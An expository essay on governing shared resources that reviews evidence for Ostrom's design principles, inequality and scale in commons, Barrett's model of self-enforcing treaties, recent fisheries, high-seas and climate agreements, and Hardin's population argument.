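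Ostrom's last principle, that management needs several levels of organisation, applies only to resources that are part of a larger system. Farmers along one ditch can watch one another, but they cannot stop farmers on the next canal upstream from taking their water. In Valencia the farmers on each canal run their own affairs, and the syndics of the seven canals meet after the Thursday court to decide when to switch to the rules for low water.

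Ostrom presented the design principles as regularities she had observed. She called them speculative and said she was not yet willing to argue that any of them was necessary. She later warned planners against designing projects to fit the list, because it doesn't specify the rules a particular place needs. She suggested using it as a set of questions, such as who monitors this forest and what they gain by doing it properly.

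### How far her own comparison goes

Ostrom compared 14 systems or groups of systems. The six she rated robust had every principle that applied to them, and by her count none of the five failures had more than three principles. The three fragile cases, including Alanya, fell in between.

The pattern is striking, but Ostrom had drawn the principles from five of the six robust cases, so those five were bound to fit. The groundwater basins near Los Angeles are a fairer test because they were not among the five. They also fitted, although she had known them since her doctorate.

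She also chose the lasting cases because they had lasted. Most commons that broke down centuries ago left nothing for a fieldworker to study, so the failed cases she studied are all from the twentieth century, in places such as the Turkish coast, Sri Lanka and California. They differ from lasting cases such as Törbel in much besides their rules, including how fast prices and populations were changing. Some commons with good boundaries and fair courts may also have failed centuries ago, and they would be missing from her sample.

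### Counting the published cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, rated how well 91 studies published after Ostrom's book supported her principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33.

They then coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures of long-term management and noted which principles each one met. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all.

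| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear who may use the resource** | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| **Clear limits to the resource itself** | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| **Rules suit local conditions** | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| **Benefits match contributions** | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| **Users can help change the rules** | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| **Somebody monitors** | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
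| **Monitors answer to the users** | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| **Penalties start small** | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| **Government tolerates users' rules** | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| **Several levels of organisation** | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature is more common among the successes. The gaps are widest for benefits that match contributions and for monitors who answer to the users. The gap is much smaller for government tolerance, because most of the failures had it too.

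The denominators are small because many authors did not mention a given feature. Cox and colleagues could code whether benefits matched contributions in only 22 of the 77 cases. Some features are also hard to judge without knowing how the commons fared. A researcher who sees a thriving forest will probably describe its rules as suited to local conditions, and might describe the same rules as unsuitable if the trees were gone. Ostrom credits Mawelle with two principles in the text of her book and three in the table. Nobody knows how many unremarkable commons went unpublished.

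Cox and colleagues suggested splitting each of three principles in two. They would separate the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource, the fit between rules and local conditions from the balance of benefits and contributions, and monitoring people from monitoring the resource. The last distinction matters because a village could catch everyone who breaks the rules and still not notice that its fish are disappearing. The principle of clear boundaries drew the most objections. In the African Sahel, neighbouring groups of herders share overlapping zones and negotiate access when the rains fail, and they know whom they have to ask. A fixed boundary could leave some of them without grass. The critics did not want open access, though.

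Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, asked whether the principles work separately or in combination. They recoded 69 of the same cases, 39 of them successes. Successful commons had 8.7 of the eleven features on average, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. No single feature was enough for success. Successes and failures differed most clearly in whether rules suited the place and benefits matched contributions, and next in whether penalties started small. Clear membership mattered more where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more for forests and canals.

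Only 27 of the 69 cases had information on every feature, and 13 of the 20 fisheries had no record of whether the monitors answered to the users. When the team treated every missing feature first as absent and then as present, the combinations of features linked to success changed. Besides the state of the resource, their measure of success included fairness among users and users' part in making decisions, which both overlap with the principles. A commons where benefits match contributions is therefore more likely to count as a success, whatever the state of its resource.

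The ranking is somewhat different for fisheries in which users and the government share control. In 2011 Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo published a study of 130 such fisheries in 44 countries. The best predictor of success was a strong local leader, which is not on Ostrom's list. Next came quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas, while enforcement mattered less. Fisheries did best when they had at least eight of the features the team looked for. Leadership, like well-suited rules, is hard to judge separately from success, because fishers tend to think well of whoever was in charge when the catch improved.

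Reem Hajjar and colleagues (2021) analyzed 643 published cases of community forestry in 51 countries. Most reported better forests and higher incomes, but many also reported that people had lost access or rights when the government made the arrangement official. Few reported gains in forests, incomes and rights together. A case counted as a success can therefore include people who lost access to a forest where they used to gather firewood without permission.

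### Do good rules make good forests?

People may organise to manage a forest because it is healthy or because it is dying. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found in 2006 that, among 95 community forests in India, those with a guard were in worse condition. A simple comparison would have suggested that guards harm forests, but Cox and colleagues report that Agrawal and Chhatre concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is in trouble. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's volume cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries by Eric Coleman and Brian Steed, who found that users with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another and that their forests were in better condition. Governments may also be more willing to grant rights over forests that are doing well, which could bias such results in the opposite direction.

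Comparing neighbouring land reduces this problem. Since 1930 India has handed parts of its state forest in the central Himalayas to village councils. In 2009 E. Somanathan, R. Prabhakar and Bhupendra Singh Mehta compared council forests with nearby state forests, allowing for differences in terrain and history. The councils conserved the trees at least as well as the state did, for roughly a tenth of the cost per hectare. The saving matters because the expense of wardens and surveys was one of the main weaknesses of state control.

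Nepal nationalised village forests in 1957 and has since reversed this on a large scale. Rules issued in 1978 allowed villages to take back some of the forests, and a 1993 law gave forest user groups much stronger rights. At Jyalachitti, in the hills near Kathmandu, the users took over a badly damaged forest in 1992, wrote their own rules and paid two guards themselves, and the trees grew back. At Dhulikhel, in the same hills, the local authorities paid the guards and banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that people had always collected, and the forest got worse.

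In 2019, Johan Oldekop and colleagues tested the effects of community forest management across Nepal. They used satellite images, census data and records of more than 18,000 community forests to compare areas with community forests to similar areas without them. Community management was associated with 37% less deforestation and 4.3% less poverty. The fall in poverty was larger where the forests were bigger and older, and smaller in the poorest areas. Matching can only account for measured differences, and villages that organised early may already have been better led. Many Nepalis have also left to work abroad, which takes pressure off the forests, but this would distort the comparison only if more people left the areas with community forests.

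In Brazil, Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) compared forest just inside the borders of Indigenous territories with forest just outside, from 1982 to 2016. Territories go through several legal stages before the president signs the final decree, which gives their inhabitants permanent and exclusive use of land that the state still owns. Baragwanath and Bayi found about two-thirds less deforestation inside the border once a territory had this decree, and no such effect before. Healthy forest is unlikely to have led to the legal rights, since the signature often comes years after the process begins, for reasons unrelated to the forest.

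An earlier study by Ariel BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found that formal rights had no effect on deforestation in 106 Indigenous lands in the Brazilian Amazon. They measured whole territories, many of them remote, while Baragwanath and Bayi looked along borders, where pressure from loggers and ranchers is greatest. Some loggers may have moved from inside the border to just outside it, which would exaggerate the difference between the two sides. The Brazilian evidence is mostly about keeping outsiders out, so it supports Ostrom's principles on boundaries and government recognition but shows little about whether people inside the border limit one another's use of the forest.

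Researchers can be sure that a rule came before its result only if they assign the rule at random. Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) did this with community monitoring of forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda and of water supplies in Brazil, China and Costa Rica. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 kept up regular monitoring for the year. In the six trials combined, monitoring modestly reduced people's use of the resource and modestly increased their knowledge of it and their satisfaction with how their community managed it. The teams planned the trials jointly, so they could not leave out a country with disappointing results.

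Two of the trials show how much the pooled average leaves out. In the Peruvian Amazon, 39 of 76 Indigenous communities received satellite alerts of forest clearing, and the project trained and paid residents to investigate them. In the first year, these communities each lost an estimated 8.4 hectares less forest than the others, but the margin of error ran from 19 hectares less to nearly 3 hectares more. In Uganda, monitoring had no clear effect on villagers' overall use of the forest, and forest loss rose in unmonitored areas. Sabrina Eisenbarth, Louis Graham and Anouk Rigterink suspected that some villagers had moved their cutting there to avoid punishment.

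The trials tested only one of Ostrom's principles, monitoring, which outsiders introduced, and tracked the results for about a year. If Baggio and colleagues are right that the principles work in combination, monitoring alone should help only a little, which is what the trials found. Nobody has yet randomly assigned the whole set of principles to villages. This would be hard to do because the principles call for villagers to help make their own rules, and an experimenter would be giving the rules to them.

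## Large commons, outsiders and unequal users

Hardin was worried about the oceans, the air and the number of people on Earth, while the lasting commons Ostrom studied were places like Törbel, with about 600 villagers. In 2014 the political scientist Eduardo Araral used this difference in scale to defend Hardin. He accepted Ostrom's criticism for small commons that local people govern, but argued that Hardin was still right about national, regional and global ones. He also questioned the evidence for the design principles, including the review that counted successes and failures among 77 published cases.

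In *Design principles in commons science* (2016), the reviewers Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold replied to Araral, disputing some of his facts but accepting two of his criticisms. They agreed that researchers struggle to separate causes that act together and often treat different outcomes, such as healthier forests and higher incomes, as one kind of success.

Ostrom had already conceded much of the argument about scale. In *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review in *Science*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues counted resources that need international cooperation, such as rivers that cross borders, among the hardest to manage. Sarker and Blomquist think Ostrom's criticism of Hardin has led readers to misunderstand her position. She never claimed that users always succeed, and in 1999 she published a list of ways they fail.

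Araral's defence still has to show that size itself makes large commons fail. Most of Ostrom's lasting commons were small, but they also had stable membership and kept outsiders away. A large commons may lack those two features as well, so its size may not be what makes it fail.

### Numbers, strangers and new buyers

The more users there are, the more patient each must be for the threat of retaliation to deter overuse. Users also find it harder to monitor one another. Ostrom cites a 1980 study of 51 farmer-run irrigation systems in the Philippines, in which 20% of systems under 50 hectares had a guard, compared with 45% of those between 50 and 100 hectares and 70% of those over 100 hectares.

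Larger groups also have an advantage, because more people can share the cost of a guard. Suppose a guard for the example pasture costs $100 a season. Eight families would pay $12.50 each, about half of what each gains by keeping to the best herd, while a hundred families would pay $1 each, about a third of their gain. Faysse reports Ostrom's view that theory gives no general prediction about group size, because size affects too many things at once.

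Large groups can also divide themselves into smaller ones. In Nepal, the farmers of the Chhattis Mauja irrigation system share its water among 44 branch canals. They count water, labour and votes in the same unit, the *kulara*, and there are 177 kulara in total. A branch with five kulara gets 5/177 of the water, does 5/177 of the work and casts five votes. Farmers then only have to monitor their own branch, and the branches monitor one another.

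Strangers are a harder problem. Ostrom wrote that users who cannot keep others out have no reason to restrict their own use. Lobster fishermen on the coast of Maine have long kept strangers out through "harbor gangs", the groups that fish from each harbour. They may tie a rope on a trap set in the wrong place, and destroy the trap if the owner ignores the warning. State law protects egg-bearing females, and the state later divided the coast into zones with elected councils. In the late 1990s the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 lobstermen.

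Sea urchins on the same coast had no such protection. Few people in Maine fished for them until the late 1980s, when buyers began to export the roe to Japan. Divers emptied one area of the coast after another, landings peaked in 1993, and the fishery collapsed within about a decade. In 2006 Fikret Berkes and colleagues called such fleets and buyers "roving bandits", because they move on to the next stock before anyone has time to make rules. Making rules took Alanya's fishers more than ten years. The comparison with lobsters is rough, since the two fisheries differ in many ways besides their rules.

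### How inequality helps and hurts

Suppose each family on the example pasture can afford eight animals, so the eight families together keep 64 animals and earn $16 each. Then seven families become poorer and can keep only three animals each, while the eighth buys what they sell. The rich family's most profitable herd is 25.5 animals. It stops there because it owns more than half of the animals and so bears more than half of the damage. The total falls to 46.5 animals, and the rent rises from $128 to about $296. The poor families earn about $19 each, up from $16. Faysse describes a similar result in a model of fishing boats by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau.

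The rich family now earns about $163, so it would refuse a limit that gave every family 4.5 animals and $40.50. Cutting the herd to the best size would bring the whole village less than $28 more, and the rich family would agree only if it still earned at least $163. In this village, inequality reduces overuse but makes an agreement on equal shares almost impossible, unless the seven poorer families can outvote the rich one.

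Inequality can also increase overuse. Suppose two fishers share 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave will triple by next season. This season each can catch up to a share of the stock equal to his share of the boats. Next season they catch all the fish and divide them in the same way.

| Smaller fisher's share of the boats | What he gets back for each tonne he leaves | What he does | Total catch over both seasons |
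|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1.5 tonnes | Waits | 300 tonnes |
| **30%** | 0.9 tonnes | Fishes now | 240 tonnes |
| **5%** | 0.15 tonnes | Fishes now | 290 tonnes |

The larger fisher always waits, but a fisher with 30% of the boats has too little at stake to wait and enough boats to do real damage. Faysse reviews a model by Jeff Dayton-Johnson and Pranab Bardhan in which moderate inequality is also worse than equality or extreme concentration.

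Field evidence is mixed as well. In 2000 Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in southern India and found that farmers cooperated less where land was unequally divided and near cities and markets. A similar study in Mexico found no clear effect of unequal landholding on income. In experiments in Colombia, poor farmers limited their use of the shared resource more than rich ones, who owned fields and had less experience of sharing. People with other ways to earn a living also tend to cooperate less, since they lose less if the resource fails.

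### Who runs the commons, and for whom

Ostrom warned of "local tyrannies", in which a leader or a small elite changes the rules only when it suits them. The danger is greatest where people cannot easily leave. When powerful members take control of a shared institution or its benefits, economists call it elite capture.

Nepal's community forests have on average been good for trees and reduced poverty, but some have benefited richer members more. Vegard Iversen and colleagues reported in 2006 that forest groups in the lowlands sold timber to their own members far below the market price, a discount worth most to households that could afford to build with timber. In 2005 Bhim Adhikari found that better-off households in the groups he studied got about three times as much income from the forest as poor ones. They owned more land and livestock, so they had more use for fodder and leaf litter.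 Giving everyone the same right to collect fodder can therefore favour households with more livestock.

The economist Bina Agarwal described in 2001 how community forest groups in India and Nepal left women out. Some allowed only one member from each household, usually a man. When committees closed a forest to let it recover, women, who gathered most of the firewood, had to walk farther or break the rules.

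In a 2009 study of groups in Gujarat and Nepal, Agarwal found that forests improved more where women held more seats on the committee. In Nepal, forests run by all-women committees regrew better than others, although officials had given these committees smaller and more degraded forests. Other differences between villages may explain some of this, and degraded forests have more room to improve. Even so, the study does not suggest that including women harms forests.

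These findings weaken Ostrom's case more than her theory. She expected people who help make rules to be more willing to follow them. A committee that excludes the main firewood collectors breaks that principle, but a researcher who counts only trees may still record it as a success.

### Many centres of decision

Ostrom proposed polycentric governance to deal with both large commons and local tyrannies. In such a system, citizens can organise several authorities at different scales, each with some independence. Local users would make the rules for their own resource. Larger governments would protect people whom local rules treat unfairly, settle conflicts between groups and pass on scientific knowledge. If one level failed, people could turn to another.

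One of Ostrom's examples is the salmon fishery of Washington State. In the mid-1970s a court upheld treaties more than a century old that entitled Indian tribes to half of the fish passing through their usual fishing grounds. The court could make the state obey, so the state had to share management with 21 tribes. Ostrom judged that this worked much better than control by state and federal agencies alone.

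In 2010 she extended the idea to climate change. She argued that cities, firms and national governments need not wait for a global treaty, because many ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits. If closing a coal plant costs a city $50 million a year and saves its people $60 million in illness, the city gains by closing it whatever anyone else does. If closing it costs $100 million, the city will keep it open, even if its smoke does $200 million of damage to the rest of the world. A $45 million contribution from the national government would reduce the city's cost to $55 million, so the city would gain by closing the plant.

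So local action can deliver the cuts whose local benefits exceed their costs, and higher levels have to pay for or require the rest. Ostrom herself also noted that factories may move to places with weaker rules, policies may conflict, and some people will claim cuts they never made.

Critics doubt that several centres of decision will balance one another. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued in 2014 that self-government often needs a state in the background to supply neutral information, help with enforcement and threaten to impose a solution if the users fail to agree. No such state exists at the global level. Tiffany Morrison and colleagues criticised research on polycentric systems in 2019 for neglecting differences in power. Having several authorities gives strong groups as well as weak ones more places to appeal. At Mawelle, the owners of the extra nets got their way by bypassing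 the other villagers and appealing to politicians.

### Treaties without an enforcer

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stop it from leaving. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked which environmental agreements can survive under these conditions. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, members choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, and if one leaves, the others choose again.

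In a simple example, a hundred identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gains. In a treaty with k members, each member cuts k units.

| Treaty | Cut by each member | Payoff of a member | Payoff if it leaves |
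|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 99.5 | |
| **Three members** | 3 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| **Four members** | 4 | 104 | 105.5 |
| **All hundred, best cuts** | 100 | 5,000 | 9,801.5 |
| **All hundred, modest cuts** | 3.7 | 363.2 | 363.1 |

A treaty among three countries is stable, but a fourth country would do better by staying out. This is true even with a thousand countries, so the treaty stays at three members, although each country would be about 500 times better off if all thousand cooperated fully.

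The last row shows the alternative, a treaty with many members and small commitments. Each country agrees to cut only 3.7 units, and if one leaves, the others each reduce their cuts by one-hundredth, so leaving no longer benefits it. The treaty achieves only about 7% of what full cooperation would, but far more than the treaty of three. Barrett's original model also allowed large treaties, but only where cooperation would add little to what countries did alone. He later described the choice between narrow, deep treaties and broad, shallow ones.

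The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did better. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Members agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members, which made it expensive to stay out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, compared the protocol with four other large cases, including the Rhine and Atlantic bluefin tuna. Research on such cases is still scarce compared with the hundreds of studies of villages.

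### Fish subsidies, the high seas and the climate

In June 2022 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed to stop subsidising illegal fishing and, with some exceptions, fishing on overfished stocks. The resulting *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* took effect on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of members had accepted it. To reach agreement, negotiators had left out the larger part of the problem, subsidies that help build fleets bigger than the fish can support. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated that in 2018 governments spent about $22 billion on subsidies that increase fishing capacity.

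Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that 42 members have not ratified the WTO's fish subsidy agreement. They take almost 20% of the world's sea catch and include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation. Full negotiations on the missing part are due to resume in 2027. If they fail, the existing agreement will lapse on 15 September 2029. This threat puts little pressure on governments that want no rules, because they would lose less than those that want strict ones.

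The United States, Indonesia and India all oppose the current WTO proposals on fishing subsidies, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*. India has nevertheless ratified the 2022 text. Governance Now's *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026) calls this pragmatic, because India gains credibility and keeps its bargaining power over the harder part of the negotiations. Countries that have joined are also slow to report. By late October 2026 only 28 members had submitted any of the required information, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026).

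The high seas treaty, which took effect on 17 January 2026, covers the waters beyond any country's control, nearly half of the planet's surface. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that membership reached 100 on 23 September, up from 60 a year earlier. Members can create protected areas but have not created any yet, and their first conference is not until January 2027. If they cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide, but a country can exempt itself from the measure by objecting on certain grounds. Joining therefore commits a government to little so far, which helps explain why so many have joined.

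Climate policy comes closest to Hardin's worries about the air. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which almost every country joined, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's latest report, emissions would fall 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if countries kept every pledge, but returning to the agreement's 1.5°C goal would require a 45% fall. Warming this century would reach about 2.6°C under the pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

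The November 2026 climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, failed to produce even a shallow overall pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear commitments on fossil fuels or more money. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for demanding more than many developing countries could accept. Decisions at the talks need consensus, so a few governments can block them, just as one family with a veto can block a village contract. Barrett's model does not explain why countries that wanted more would refuse a weak text. They may have feared that it would make weak commitments seem acceptable.

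Around 80 countries signed up, without the rest, to a shared goal of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. This fits Ostrom's argument well, because a country that electrifies may also import less fuel and have cleaner air. But nobody can enforce the goal, and signing up to it does not in itself reduce emissions. Emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015. Cheaper solar power and slower growth in heavy industry may account for much of the slowdown, so the figures do not show how much the treaty or smaller coalitions contributed.

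Barrett's theory predicts the form of these agreements better than Ostrom's does. All three attracted many countries by requiring little of them. Ostrom's account better explains why some governments do more than a treaty requires, but their efforts have so far fallen well short of what is needed to limit climate change.

### Births since 1968

Population was Hardin's main case, and he predicted that "freedom to breed will bring ruin to all." He thought that appeals to conscience would fail and that only compulsion could stop population growth. If he was right, birth rates should have stayed high wherever people remained free to choose how many children to have.

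In 1968, women worldwide had about five children each on average. The UN's latest population projections, from 2024, put the figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In more than half of all countries, fertility is below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level at which each generation replaces itself. The world's population has more than doubled since Hardin wrote, from about 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, but IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

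The decline may be faster than the UN projects. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that global fertility is already below replacement and that the world's population will peak in 2056.

Some governments did use force. In the 1970s China pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children, and local officials sometimes forced women to have abortions. Fertility fell from almost six births per woman to under three before the one-child policy began in 1980. That policy lasted until 2015 and also relied on fines, sterilisations and forced abortions. India sterilised millions of people during its state of emergency in 1975–77, many of them under pressure or by force, and voters removed the government in 1977.

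Coercion probably sped up the fall in China's fertility, though researchers disagree about how much the one-child policy added to a decline that was already under way. China's fertility is now only about one birth per woman, and its government wants more births. Coercion cannot explain the worldwide fall in fertility. Brazil's fertility fell from about six in 1960 to about 1.6, though it never had a national programme to limit births. Iran's fell from more than six in the early 1980s to about two by the early 2000s, mainly after the government offered free contraception, although it also withdrew some benefits for a fourth child.

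Hardin wrongly assumed that parents would always gain from another child, as his herdsman gains from another animal. He concentrated on the costs that a welfare state spreads over everybody and said little about those that parents bear themselves. As more children survived, stayed in school and moved to cities, parents needed fewer births and spent more on each child. Women with education and jobs gave up more income to raise a family, and contraception made it easier to stop having children. Similarly, a herder won't buy a cow that costs more than it will sell for, even if his neighbours would bear part of the damage.

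Hardin could answer that growth has already done great harm, since a population of 8.3 billion puts far more pressure on the air and the oceans than one of 3.5 billion did. That supports his concern about population size, but not his case against the freedom to choose how many children to have. He could also use an argument he took from Charles Galton Darwin, that people who choose small families will eventually give way to those who don't. Two generations are too few to test it. The Amish, a North American religious community with large families, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would outnumber today's US population in about two centuries, but only if their descendants kept wanting large families throughout.
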